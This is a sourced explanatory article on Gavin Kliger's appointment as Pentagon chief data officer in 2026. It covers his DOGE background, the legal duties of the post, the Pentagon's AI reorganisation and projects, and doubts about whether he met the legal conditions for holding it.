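# Gavin Kliger's appointment as the Pentagon's chief data officer

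## The appointment of 6 March 2026 and the people involved

The US Department of Defense named Gavin Kliger, an American software engineer, as its chief data officer on 6 March 2026. A chief data officer is responsible for how a federal agency manages, shares and protects its data. Kliger's job also put him in day-to-day charge of the department's artificial intelligence projects. He no longer holds the job, having reportedly left in April. In July, Jeans reported in *Exclusive-DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup with $1.4 billion valuation* that Kliger had co-founded Cathedral, a company that hopes to win US government contracts for AI-driven cyber operations.

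The appointment was contentious from the first day. Kliger had entered government through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort inspired by Elon Musk. He had also reposted a white supremacist and a self-described misogynist on social media, though he denies supporting extremists. The appointment came at an awkward time, one day after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, a supply chain risk following a dispute over what the military could do with those models.

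### The department, its leaders and DOGE

The Pentagon, the Department of Defense and the Department of War are the same body. "Pentagon" is the name of the department's headquarters and, by custom, of the department itself. Congress named it the Department of Defense in 1949. In September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that revived an older name, Department of War, as a second title, and both have been used since, sometimes side by side. Kliger's official biography, the U.S. Department of War's *Gavin Kliger*, has the new name in its title line and the old one in the web page's banner.

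Pete Hegseth, a former Fox News presenter and Army National Guard officer, ran the department when it appointed Kliger. He took office in January 2025 and made faster buying and fielding of technology one of his main priorities. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push* places the appointment in the context of Pentagon guidance from January 2026, which reorganised several of its agencies and was meant to speed up the acquisition of new equipment. Hegseth has criticised the older structures as slow and averse to risk.

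Emil Michael, a former senior executive at the ride-hailing company Uber, led the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, which announced the appointment. Perez, a reporter at the trade site MeriTalk, found the announcement on the chief technology officer's profile on X, while DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* credits the directorate. Both refer to the same announcement from the same office, because Michael was also the department's chief technology officer.

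DOGE was never legally a department, and its boundaries were always vague. At the end of 2024, Trump chose Musk and the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy to lead it, and they promised it would abolish itself by 4 July 2026. Its staff then turned up at federal agencies, often with little warning, and overruled career officials and sometimes Trump's own appointees. Musk spoke of cutting $2 trillion from federal spending. More than 250,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, by Jeans's account, but total spending rose over the following year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026).

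Nobody outside the government has a full list of who worked for DOGE. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, made the most systematic count in its *DOGE* (2026), identifying 206 people who held DOGE positions in the Executive Office of the President between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026. The count does not cover DOGE work done from posts in other agencies. Kliger's early title was at one of those agencies, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring.

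Other people from DOGE also moved into senior government jobs. Nearly two dozen people hired or vetted through DOGE were still in government in July 2026, according to a *Washington Post* analysis of court records and government documents carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Jeremy Lewin, who had overseen much of the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, was by then directing foreign assistance at the State Department.

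### What the Pentagon announced

The directorate announced the appointment on X. It described Kliger as "a key leader in executing the department's AI strategy" and put him in charge of the "day-to-day alignment and execution" of its AI projects. It promised that his oversight would keep those projects focused on their strategic purpose, get them the data they needed and produce results "at record speed".

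"Alignment" here is a management term for keeping the projects consistent with one another and with the strategy. This matches the official biography, which gives Kliger the task of making sure that the projects do not conflict. In AI safety, the word instead refers to making a model's aims match what its designers and users intend.

The post said Kliger would be "working directly with America's frontier AI labs to support the warfighter". Frontier AI labs are the few companies that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; "warfighter" is the Pentagon's term for its service members. The Pentagon was bringing OpenAI's ChatGPT into GenAI.mil, the internal platform through which its staff use commercial AI models, but it had broken with Anthropic within the previous two weeks. People familiar with the matter later told Jeans that Kliger was involved in the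 department's legal fight with Anthropic.

The same post included a statement from Kliger, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's new chief data officer to push 'AI capabilities to warfighters'* (2026) quotes in full. He wrote of "a global competition for military AI dominance" in which the United States had to extend its lead. He described his mission as combining the inventiveness of private companies with the department's knowledge of operations to get advanced AI to the forces quickly, and said he would do this by driving "pace-setting projects with wartime urgency". Pace-setting projects are the priority AI projects that the Pentagon's AI strategy singles out for fast delivery.

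That statement does not contain the word "data", which is odd for a chief data officer. The directorate's part of the post mentions data only as something the AI projects need access to. The official biography fits the title better, since it puts the department's data architecture first and the AI projects second. Together, the texts suggest that the Pentagon wanted someone to push AI projects along and saw control of data as a means of doing so. This reading is only tentative, because such announcements are publicity and the Pentagon did not immediately reply when the news agency Reuters asked for more information.

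### Two versions of the news

The defence and government technology press treated the appointment as personnel news. DefenseScoop opened with Kliger's task of leading the adoption of AI, then described him as a software engineer who had spent five years at the data company Databricks before advising the director of the Office of Personnel Management on technology. Breaking Defense covered him alongside James "Aaron" Bishop, whom the Pentagon had named chief information security officer that week. *Gavin Kliger Named Pentagon Chief Data Officer* (Edwards, 2026) appeared three days later under the heading of executive moves. DefenseScoop, Breaking Defense, GovCIO Media & Research and Perez all covered his DOGE past, but none of them mentioned the social media posts.

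Reuters mentioned the posts in its first sentence. It ran at least three versions of the story under one headline, and they differ in what they report of Kliger's side. The shortest and probably earliest version, *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts* (Alper, 2026), mentions the reposts and says the Pentagon did not comment, but does not say whether anyone had approached Kliger. A longer version, by Alper and Satter, adds that he "did not immediately return a message". The updated story, which is the version to rely on, includes an emailed response from Kliger. He said he was honoured to take the job and that the idea that he supported bigots, extremists or white supremacists was "categorically untrue".

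Across versions of the Reuters story, the opening line kept the substance of its claim that Kliger had "boosted white supremacists and misogynists online". The plurals are broader than the evidence in the stories, where Reuters names one white supremacist, Nick Fuentes, and one self-described misogynist, Andrew Tate. Many later readers probably saw the denial in other outlets, such as PYMNTS, a business news site that repeated it word for word. Anyone who read only an early version of the Reuters story would not know that Kliger had responded.

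The Reuters stories don't mention GenAI.mil, Databricks or any of Kliger's other engineering work, so readers can't judge from them whether he could do the job. The trade press covered that work at length but left out the reason many people objected to him.

The trade accounts also need some care where they describe his achievements. GenAI.mil went live in December 2025 and had a million unique users two months later, according to GovCIO Media & Research, and Kliger had worked on it as a member of the Pentagon's DOGE team. How large was his part? GovCIO Media & Research wrote that he "helped launch" the platform, Breaking Defense that he "helped oversee" the launch, and Perez that he "oversaw" it. DefenseScoop called his role critical but made clear that this was the Pentagon's own description. These are four different claims, and the strongest of them has no more evidence behind it than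 the weakest. (The user figure, for its part, is a count of people who have used the platform, and a person who tried it once counts as much as one who relies on it daily.)

In their headlines, Reuters described Kliger as leading the Pentagon's "AI efforts" and DefenseScoop described him as leading its adoption of AI, but the directorate itself had called him only "a key leader". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, a separate post from chief data officer, leads the adoption of AI and data tools across the department.

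### From January 2025 to December 2026

Kliger stayed in the news after he left, mostly because of Cathedral. In October, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) described a draft report in which Cathedral claimed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems.

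| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump returns to office and sets up DOGE. Hegseth becomes defense secretary. Kliger enters government. |
| During 2025 | Kliger works for DOGE at a string of agencies, among them the Internal Revenue Service and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Reuters reports on his social media posts. |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil goes live. Kliger is on the Pentagon's DOGE team. |
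| January 2026 | Hegseth issues the Pentagon's AI strategy. |
| 26 February 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refuses to let the military use Claude without the company's limits. |
| 5 March 2026 | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk. |
| 6 March 2026 | The Pentagon names Kliger as chief data officer. |
| April 2026 | Kliger reportedly leaves the post. |
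| 4 July 2026 | DOGE reaches its end date. |
| July 2026 | Jeans reports that Cathedral has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. |
| 5 August 2026 | GAO publishes its count of DOGE personnel. |
| 26 October 2026 | Yildirim reports on Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems. |
| December 2026 | Kliger is out of government. |

On 19 July The Philadelphia Inquirer still listed Kliger as the Pentagon's chief data officer. Within days Jeans wrote that Kliger had held the post "until recently", and TNW's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (2026) also put his service in the past. Jeans is the more reliable source, having written about the company Kliger had gone on to found. The Inquirer mentioned him only in passing, in a tally that drew on court records and government documents, which can easily be out of date.

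### The questions an appointment has to answer

The appointment raises questions about what the job is, what power comes with it, who may hold it, and whether Kliger, less than six years out of university, had the experience it calls for.

Officials had to decide whether Kliger's public posts mattered. They could have done so when reviewing his character and conduct for federal employment, or when separately deciding whether to give him access to classified information. There is also the question of whether he owned shares in companies that his decisions could affect and, if so, whether he had to sell them or stay out of those decisions.

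The next questions are about conduct. One is what Kliger did in his few weeks in the job, during a fight with one of the labs he was supposed to work with. Another is what a former official may ask of the department he has just left when his new company wants its contracts. A third is how much of this anyone outside the government can establish from the public record.

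## What the Pentagon's chief data officer does

Congress requires every federal agency to have a chief data officer, and most of the duties it set are routine: knowing what data the agency holds, keeping it in usable formats, protecting it and publishing what the public may see. The department's own leaders put Kliger in charge of the AI projects, which is not one of the duties Congress set.

### Fourteen duties in federal law

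The duties come from the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act, which Trump signed in January 2019. Its provisions on chief data officers now stand in section 3520 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44*. Under that section the head of each agency must designate a chief data officer, subject to conditions on the person's status and experience. The officer must then:

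1. "be responsible for lifecycle data management", from the creation of data to its disposal;
2. coordinate with the officials who use, protect, share and produce data, so that the agency has the data it needs;
3. "manage data assets of the agency", which includes standardising formats, sharing data and publishing it where the law allows;
4. consult the agency's statistical official about duties 3 and 5;
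5. carry out the agency's obligations under other sections of the same chapter, on matters such as collecting information from the public and keeping an inventory of data;
6. bring the agency's data into line with best practice, as far as practicable;
7. engage employees, contractors and the public in using the agency's public data;
8. help the performance improvement officer, who tracks the agency's progress towards its goals, to find and use data;
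9. help the evaluation officer, who studies whether programmes work, to obtain data;
10. review how the agency's infrastructure affects access to data, and work with the chief information officer to reduce barriers;
11. see that the agency "maximizes the use of data", including for evidence, cybersecurity and better operations;
12. identify points of contact for open data;
13. act as the agency's liaison on using existing data for statistical purposes;
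14. comply with the rules on confidential statistical data, including any required training and certification.

The list does not mention artificial intelligence, although duty 11 is broad enough to cover supplying data to an AI project. Most of the duties use mild verbs such as "coordinate", "consult", "help" and "review". Congress gave the officer many responsibilities but did not add the power to order other parts of the agency to hand over their data. The job is hard to do without that power at the Pentagon, where the Army, Navy and Air Force each run their own systems.

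The officer must also report each year to one Senate committee and one House committee on any requirements the agency could not carry out and what it would need to carry them out. The report is a weak check on an officer who neglects public data in favour of other work, because that same officer writes it.

### From a separate post to part of an AI office

The Pentagon had a chief data officer before the law required one. Michael Conlin took the job in 2018, working for the chief management officer, who then ran the department's business operations. David Spirk, from US Special Operations Command, succeeded him in 2020, after the post had moved to the chief information officer's organisation. Both dealt mainly with data policy. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a separate body set up in 2018, handled AI.

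Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense under President Joe Biden, brought data and AI together in one office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, her memo of 8 December 2021 created a Chief Digital and AI Officer to replace the center and report directly to the deputy secretary. Hicks later said this reporting line would produce an "empowered" CDAO, an abbreviation used for both the officer and the office. The office opened in 2022 and absorbed the chief data officer's staff and the team behind Advana, the department's main data analytics platform. Its first head was Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft.

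From then on, the chief data officer worked for someone whose job included AI. The office's first plan, the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), treated data and AI as layers of one thing. Its "AI Hierarchy of Needs" put first what the CDAO's timeline calls "precursors necessary for sustainable AI at scale", the most basic of which is good data.

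The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) reported directly to the deputy secretary for about three and a half years. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January 2026, a memo from Hegseth, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), grouped the CDAO with five other technology bodies under Michael as chief technology officer. Cameron Stanley became Chief Digital and AI Officer in the same reorganisation, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*.

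Two former heads of the old AI center doubted that the move would go smoothly. Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense (2026) that he liked the rationale but saw a "blurring of lines" between the chief technology officer and the bodies below, and wrote, "I predict friction ahead." Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at the center, agreed. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Stanley's deputy, Andrew Mapes, acknowledged the concern about "moving AI down" but said that the change had made AI more prominent and freed the office to move faster. Mapes was assessing his own office, a few months in. The move also left two officials, rather than one, between the chief data officer and the deputy secretary.

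In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and on 13 November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which restates the official release, reports that existing programmes will continue without interruption. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not mark a technical milestone or change any existing regulation.

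### Who decides what

Four Pentagon officials have titles that are easy to confuse, and each has some say over data or AI.

| Post | What the official decides | Holder in March 2026 | Latest named holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief data officer | How the department organises its data and opens it to users; under Kliger, also how the priority AI projects fit together | Gavin Kliger | No successor publicly named |
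| Chief Digital and AI Officer | Which data and AI tools to spread across the department, how to measure their use, and when to order the release of data | Cameron Stanley | Cameron Stanley, as head of the Super Intelligence Office |
| Chief information officer | Policy for networks, cybersecurity, communications and radio spectrum | Kirsten Davies | Kirsten Davies (November 2026) |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Technology priorities, and what to do when a part of the department refuses a request for data | Emil Michael | Emil Michael (May 2026) |

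The chief data officer works inside Stanley's organisation, whose website carried Kliger's official biography, while the chief information officer works outside it. The Department of War's *About DoW CIO* describes the chief information officer as the secretary's principal adviser on information technology and cybersecurity, and the job requires Senate confirmation. Roughly, the chief information officer manages the systems that carry and protect information, while the chief data officer manages the information and who can use it. Their work constantly overlaps, since a team with permission to use a dataset still needs a secure system to use it on.

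Davies may soon leave. In *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*, Matishak (2026) reported on 23 November that Trump intends to nominate her as national cyber director, and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will fill that role until the Senate confirms her.

It is unclear who, if anyone, holds the chief data officer's post. By late November the Super Intelligence Office's leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes, so the public could not learn from the office's website who was carrying out the fourteen duties. Pentagon spokespeople would not give Vincent an updated list, but an unnamed source told her that several senior posts in the office were unfilled. The chief data officer's post may be one of them, or the Pentagon may have chosen not to list the person who holds it.

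### Federated data and the data decrees

According to his biography, Kliger was in charge of the "strategic design and implementation" of the department's "federated data architecture". In a federated system, data stays with whoever collected it. The Navy, for example, keeps its ship maintenance records on its own systems. A shared catalogue lets people elsewhere find out that the records exist, and a set of standard connections lets an approved user's software read them. Copying everything into one central store would make the data simpler to search, but the store would be expensive to build for an organisation of three million people and a very attractive target for spies.

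Federation has a cost of its own, since the service that holds the data can say no. Hicks tried to deal with this in May 2021, in a memo titled "Creating Data Advantage". It contained five "data decrees", which in plain words come to this:

1. Share data as widely as possible, because it belongs to the whole department.
2. List data in the department's federated catalogue, with a description of how to connect to it.
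3. Give other systems automated access, through standard connections that no single supplier owns.
4. Store data so that it does not depend on one make of hardware or software.
5. Protect data with good practice on identity checks, access, encryption and monitoring.

The third and fourth decrees concern suppliers as much as the military services. A company that stores military data in a format only its own software can read has some control over the data, whatever its contract says about ownership. The CDAO later addressed the same problem with Open DAGIR, a scheme that lets several companies supply tools that work together while the government keeps ownership of its data. The Department of War's announcement, *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities*, presents the scheme as building on the decrees.

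The decrees did not work very well at first. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel of outside advisers, held discussions across the department and concluded that "data access remains the central enterprise-level obstacle" to sharing and using data. It found that the decrees had been "difficult to operationalize" and blamed unfocused implementation. Without enforcement, even a decree that everyone accepts in principle does not change what a reluctant service does.

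In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth directed the CDAO to enforce the decrees and every part of the department to comply. The services and agencies had 30 days, until 8 February, to deliver their current data catalogues. According to AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026), a companion memo reorganised Advana around a new War Data Platform, which is supposed to give users standardised and secure access to trusted data, and split off a separate capability for financial management.

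Hegseth did not mention the chief data officer in the strategy. He assigned enforcement to the CDAO, and Kliger's biography shows that at least some of that work then passed to Kliger. Kliger's power over other people's data therefore came from Hegseth through Stanley's office.

### The seven pace-setting projects

The same strategy created the pace-setting projects that Kliger was to oversee. Hegseth wanted them to demonstrate a new way of working, with a single accountable leader for each project, tight timetables and measurable results. The projects were also meant to get shared equipment built. The CDAO was to make available to the rest of the department any computing power, data or policy changes that a project obtained.

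| Project | Area | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Discover, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI, by pairing elite units with technology companies and other innovators |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents that help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-enabled simulation and feed its results back into development and operations |
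| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Put leading commercial AI models in the hands of all three million staff, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write the playbook for building and deploying AI agents in office work |

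An AI agent here is a program that uses an AI model to do multi-step tasks with little human direction. "Enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for its administrative side.

Each of the seven projects had to hold a first demonstration, run by the system's eventual users, by 9 July 2026, six months after the memo. Until then, project leaders were to show their progress to Feinberg and Michael every month. Each military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the seven, and the CDAO had to rank these by speed and impact. New commercial models were to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release.

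GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026), an analysis written for government contractors, contrasts the new strategy's near-term, measurable efforts with the broad vision of the usual defence strategy. The dates are near-term, but only some of the aims are clearly measurable. The Pentagon can count how many staff can use GenAI.mil and at which classification levels. It is hard to tell from Project Grant's description what would count as success, and "hours not years" for Open Arsenal has no stated starting or finishing point. A first demonstration is also a low bar, since a team could meet the July deadline with a system that only its first users had tried.

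The CDAO led Agent Network, one of the projects, in partnership with several of the regional commands that direct US forces, including those for the Pacific and Latin America, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Such a project needs data from its partner commands and from the services that supply their forces, and each may have its own classification rules and reasons for caution.

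Kliger arrived eight weeks into the six-month period, when the catalogues were already due, and reportedly left before the demonstrations were due. This limits how much credit or blame he can take for either.

### When a military service refuses

In a hypothetical case under the rules Hegseth laid down in January 2026, the Ender's Foundry team wants radar recordings from past Navy exercises to make its simulations more realistic. The Navy would rather not release them because they would reveal how well its ships detect aircraft.

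1. The team looks for the recordings in the Navy's data catalogue, which should show what the Navy holds and how to get access.
2. The team takes its request to the CDAO, which puts it to the Navy. While Kliger was chief data officer this would naturally have been his business, since he had to enforce the decrees and see that the projects got their data. The request has to come from the CDAO because the rule on refusals covers only "CDAO data requests".
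3. The Navy agrees or refuses. Hegseth did not specify how senior an officer must be to refuse.
4. If the Navy refuses, it must justify the refusal to Michael, the under secretary, within seven days.
5. Michael either settles the matter or passes it up to Feinberg, the deputy secretary, who decides.

There is also a shorter route. Hegseth authorised the CDAO to "direct release of any DoW data to cleared users with valid purpose", as long as this was "consistent with security guidelines". Stanley's office could therefore order the Navy to hand over the recordings at the second step. But the Navy could object that its guidelines do not allow recordings of this kind to leave Navy systems, or that some members of the team lack the right clearance, and the dispute would still go to Michael.

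The seven-day limit is less strict than it looks. Hegseth did not specify whether the seven days run from the request or from the refusal. He set no time limit for answering a request, so the seven days may never begin if a service neither agrees nor refuses. He also set no limit on how long Michael and Feinberg can take. The rule's main effect is to shift work from the team requesting data to the service refusing it. The team used to have to find someone senior enough to overturn a refusal, but now the service has to defend its refusal in a letter to a senior official. Many officers would probably rather release the dataset.

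Some refusals would hold up because the monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that Hegseth told Michael to establish can waive the department's own requirements but not those in statute. If the recordings came with sailors' medical records, for example, privacy law would still apply. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, compares the strategy's demands for speed with the binding rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, and programme managers have to satisfy both. The under secretary for intelligence and security is responsible for a parallel process for intelligence data.

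### One person for data and AI projects

Data and AI had shared an office since 2022, but Kliger's appointment combined them in the chief data officer's own job. Conlin and Spirk, who held the post before the merger, had no AI projects to run, and after the merger the CDAO was responsible for both areas. According to Kliger's biography, the chief data officer personally oversees all seven pace-setting projects. The projects were only two months old, so it is hard to say whether the Pentagon had enlarged the post on principle or had simply found someone to take on new work.

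The best argument for the arrangement is the Defense Innovation Board's finding about access to data. If poor access holds projects back, it makes sense to put them under the official who can get the data. Someone who sees all seven projects can notice that two teams want the same Navy recordings and ask for them once. That official also learns quickly from the teams' complaints which parts of the catalogue are out of date. A chief data officer without projects can spend years on standards that no one uses, and the early history of the decrees suggests this is a real danger.

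The statute requires the chief data officer both to supply data and to protect it. These duties conflict whenever a service has a good reason to refuse to share its data. An official whose projects must show progress every month has a strong incentive to see the Navy's objection as an obstruction. Hegseth's strategy adds to that incentive. He told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not make clear which sense of "alignment" he meant.

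The appeal process does not fully correct for this. Michael and Feinberg, who rule on refusals, also receive the monthly progress reports. They have wider responsibilities than a project's overseer and more to lose from a serious leak, so they may well take a service's objection seriously. But no official involved is mainly concerned with protecting data. The chief information officer comes closest, and Hegseth gave that official no formal part in deciding refusals.

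The fourteen duties would fill most people's time in a department this size. Those with no bearing on AI, such as publishing data and helping evaluators, are the easiest to put off because few people inside the Pentagon would complain.

Kliger shared oversight of the pace-setting projects with others. In April 2026 Mapes was listed on the CDAO's website as overseeing their "execution", much the same task that Kliger had been given in the March announcement. Each project also had its own leader, and Stanley ranked above them all. Mapes and Kliger may have divided the work sensibly, with Mapes running the projects and Kliger supplying the data and settling conflicts between projects. But the published job descriptions do not specify this division, and Hegseth had asked for single accountable leaders.

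## Who may hold the post, and Kliger's experience

The law that requires agencies to have a chief data officer also limits who may hold the post. Kliger's engineering career arguably gives him some of the experience the law calls for. It is unclear whether he met the law's condition on employment status, and Congress gave the Pentagon no discretion over that condition.

### What Congress requires of the person

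Under the U.S. Code, the head of each agency must designate "a nonpolitical appointee employee in the agency" as chief data officer. The officer must be an employee of the agency, which seems to rule out somebody on loan from another one. The officer must also not be a political appointee, meaning a person whom an administration picks for a job outside the career civil service and who normally leaves when that administration does. The CDO Council, on which the agencies' chief data officers sit, repeats the bar on political appointees in its description of the post.

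The agency head must choose the chief data officer "on the basis of demonstrated training and experience" in managing, governing, collecting, analysing, protecting, using and disseminating data. Governing data includes writing and maintaining standards for it, so that "date of birth", for example, has the same meaning and format in every system. Congress also listed statistical techniques for protecting confidential data, such as de-identification, which means removing or blurring details so that nobody can tell who a record is about.

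Congress required no minimum years of experience and no specific degree, so a sympathetic secretary could accept many kinds of career. The secretary has less latitude on employment status, because a person either is a political appointee or is not. Section 3520 contains no exception for urgent needs and no penalty for an agency that designates the wrong kind of employee, so enforcement depends mostly on pressure from Congress.

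The section gives no reason for excluding political appointees, but the chief data officer's duties suggest one. The officer protects confidential statistics and publishes data that may embarrass the administration, and someone who owes the job to that administration is in a poor position to do either.

### Was Kliger a political appointee?

Kliger entered government on the day of Trump's second inauguration. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2025), he joined the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) on 20 January 2025 as a senior adviser to its director, on a "temporary transitional appointment". The court calls him only "OPM-5", but *Exhibit E* (2026), which the unions and employees suing OPM filed in April 2026, matches that alias to his name.

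Several details suggest that the post was political. Twelve days before the inauguration, OPM's outgoing acting director, Shriver (2025), explained in *Governmentwide Temporary Transition Schedule C Authority* how agencies could make temporary Schedule C appointments for the change of administration. Schedule C covers confidential and policy-making jobs filled by political appointees. Kliger's appointment sounds like one of these, though the court does not identify it as such. OPM (2021) had also listed his title, "Senior Advisor to the Director for Technology and Delivery", among its staff appointments for the incoming Biden-Harris administration. On Kliger's first evening, someone phoned OPM's technical staff to demand access to its systems for a "political team" of six that included him. The label was not entirely accurate, because the six also included the new acting director, a career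 employee.

OPM converted Kliger to a "permanent" employee on 18 February 2025, waiving the background investigation that normally comes first. His permanent status does not rule out that he was a political appointee, because it means only that the appointment has no fixed end date, and political appointees can hold such appointments too.

In August 2025, an OPM spokesperson confirmed that everyone first appointed to a DOGE role and still in government held a political position, according to Government Executive's *All remaining DOGE staff are in political positions* (2025). This is the best evidence on Kliger's status that year. He was still at OPM, so he was a political appointee that summer if the statement covered him. It may not have, because the spokesperson named nobody, and the government's lawyers had argued three months earlier that the staff at issue in the lawsuit were simply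 OPM employees.

His time at OPM ended on 27 December 2025, according to the dates in *Exhibit E*. The Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed under what authority it then employed him. Its lawful options included hiring rules for "highly qualified experts", which let it bring in outside specialists quickly without making them political appointees. The job's influence does not prove that it was political either, because an OPM rule that took effect on 9 March 2026, three days after the appointment, created a schedule for career posts that shape policy.

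A move from a political job to a nonpolitical one should have left a record, because OPM is supposed to review such moves before they happen, whether the new job is in the competitive civil service or outside it. According to Government Executive's summary, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit covering 2016 to January 2021 found that OPM had refused about a fifth of the requests, and that agencies had made 23% of the moves before asking.

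The form recording Kliger's hiring would show whether his appointment was political, because it states the legal authority for the appointment. If the form shows a political appointment, Hegseth's department broke the law by making him chief data officer, regardless of his skill as an engineer. Even if Kliger's name were missing from the public list of political posts, his appointment could still be political, because GAO's *Federal Workforce Data* (2026) found that the list omits some agencies and positions.

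### Berkeley, LinkedIn and Databricks

Kliger earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020. His official U.S. Department of War biography lists jobs at LinkedIn and Databricks and describes his focus as "big data engineering, artificial intelligence, and large-scale system architecture".

Kliger's most relevant experience is at Databricks, which sells software that organisations use to store, process and analyse very large amounts of data. Its engineers work on problems that a chief data officer has to manage. DefenseScoop's figure of five years there is slightly high, since he graduated in 2020 and joined the government in January 2025. It also leaves almost no time for LinkedIn after university, so he may have worked at LinkedIn as a student. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, notes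 that he has also been "identified as formerly working at Twitter" before Musk bought it, though his official biography omits Twitter.

Kliger's financial disclosure, which the news organisation ProPublica published, lists him as a senior software engineer at Databricks. Engineers at that level design systems and often guide junior colleagues. They do not usually decide what data a company may collect, who may see it or how long to keep it, and nothing in Kliger's biography suggests that he did.

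Kliger took unpaid, indefinite leave from Databricks when he joined the government. He announced the move in an online newsletter post titled "Why DOGE", and its subtitle mentioned giving up a seven-figure salary "to save America". According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, readers who paid $1,000 a month to unlock the post found the rest of it blank. His disclosure lists $251,000 in salary and bonus from Databricks, so the seven-figure sum presumably included shares.

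### A year of short assignments

Kliger's main government job in 2025 was at OPM, where his biography credits him with directing "strategic technical modernization efforts", but he spent much of the year at other agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes him setting five government laptops on a conference table and asking for a sixth, which would give him access at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). At the time, he had two job titles at OPM and positions at the Department of Agriculture and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and was helping to dismantle the US Agency for International Development (USAID). OPM also lent him to the General Services Administration and the US Agency for Global Media, and in April he arrived at the Federal Trade Commission.

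The evidence for what Kliger himself did at these agencies is much thinner in some cases than in others, and it doesn't support crediting or blaming him for everything that happened there.

On his first day at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), Kliger received administrator access to the government's systems for advertising jobs, hiring people and reviewing their performance. By then he had acknowledged reading OPM's security and privacy training, which staff received as a document without the usual quiz because the online course was down. In June 2025 Judge Denise Cote found that OPM had broken the law by opening records on tens of millions of people to DOGE staff who had shown no credible need for them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York had argued for the government, in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2025), that OPM vetted these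 employees properly and followed its safeguards consistently.

OPM committed the unlawful act. An internal audit does not show Kliger logging in to any of the systems by 6 March, although the audit contained errors and career staff sometimes extracted data for DOGE on request. The episode is weak evidence that he misused data, but it does show that he learned how the government handles data in an office whose leaders had disregarded its ordinary controls.

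Shortly before 1 a.m. on 3 February 2025, Kliger emailed USAID staff from an agency address and ordered them to work from home. Musk had already said he wanted to shut the agency down. Courts have since identified Kliger as a participant in its workforce cuts, but no public evidence shows that he decided to close the agency.

Kliger's work at the Agriculture Department is much better documented, because internal emails came out in a lawsuit and NOTUS examined them in July 2025. He wanted the department to review its climate-related grants and to finish cutting another $120 million within days. On 19 February a policy official drafted guidance and asked Lynn Moaney, the deputy chief financial officer, whether it captured "what Gavin is looking for". Under the draft, staff were to report grants for climate work, such as climate modelling and consulting, that did not demonstrably benefit farmers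 or producers.

Moaney sent the text to Kliger for approval and warned him that the deadline was unrealistic, because somebody had to open and read every grant. Kliger approved it with some changes and agreed to more time. In return, he asked whether staff could review all the climate grants in the longer period and so exceed the target "significantly". He also offered AI tools for reviewing grants, which he said would not be ready for some time. That night he told Moaney that the secretary, Brooke Rollins, supported the goal and the review, and that he was preparing a memo for her to sign.

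Kliger took these actions himself, and they amount to setting policy. He is less clearly responsible for the larger total often attributed to him. By late March the department had terminated more than $1.2 billion of awards since Trump's return, ten times the target Kliger had pressed for. NOTUS attributes those terminations to the department's DOGE team, and some may have had nothing to do with climate or with Kliger. The department's spokesperson said the team's members worked at Rollins's direction.

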